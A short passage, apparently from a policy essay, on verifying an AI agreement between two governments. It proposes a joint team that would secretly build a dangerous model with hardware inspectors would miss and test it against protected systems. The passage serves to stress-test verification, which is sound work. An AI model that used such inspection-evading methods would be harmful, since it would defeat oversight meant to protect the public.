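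A model too weak to matter this year may be followed by a dangerous one. At a factor of 3 a year, a training run just below the floor would be nine times as effective after two years. The two governments would therefore have to keep checking what a cheat could achieve. Perhaps a joint team could build the most dangerous model it can with hardware and methods that inspectors would miss, then try it against copies of protected systems. The governments would learn more from this than from estimates of g, although a failed attack by the joint team would not prove that a secret laboratory would fail too. If the attack succeeded, they would have to restrict research and hardware much more severely or admit that their agreement left this threat in place.
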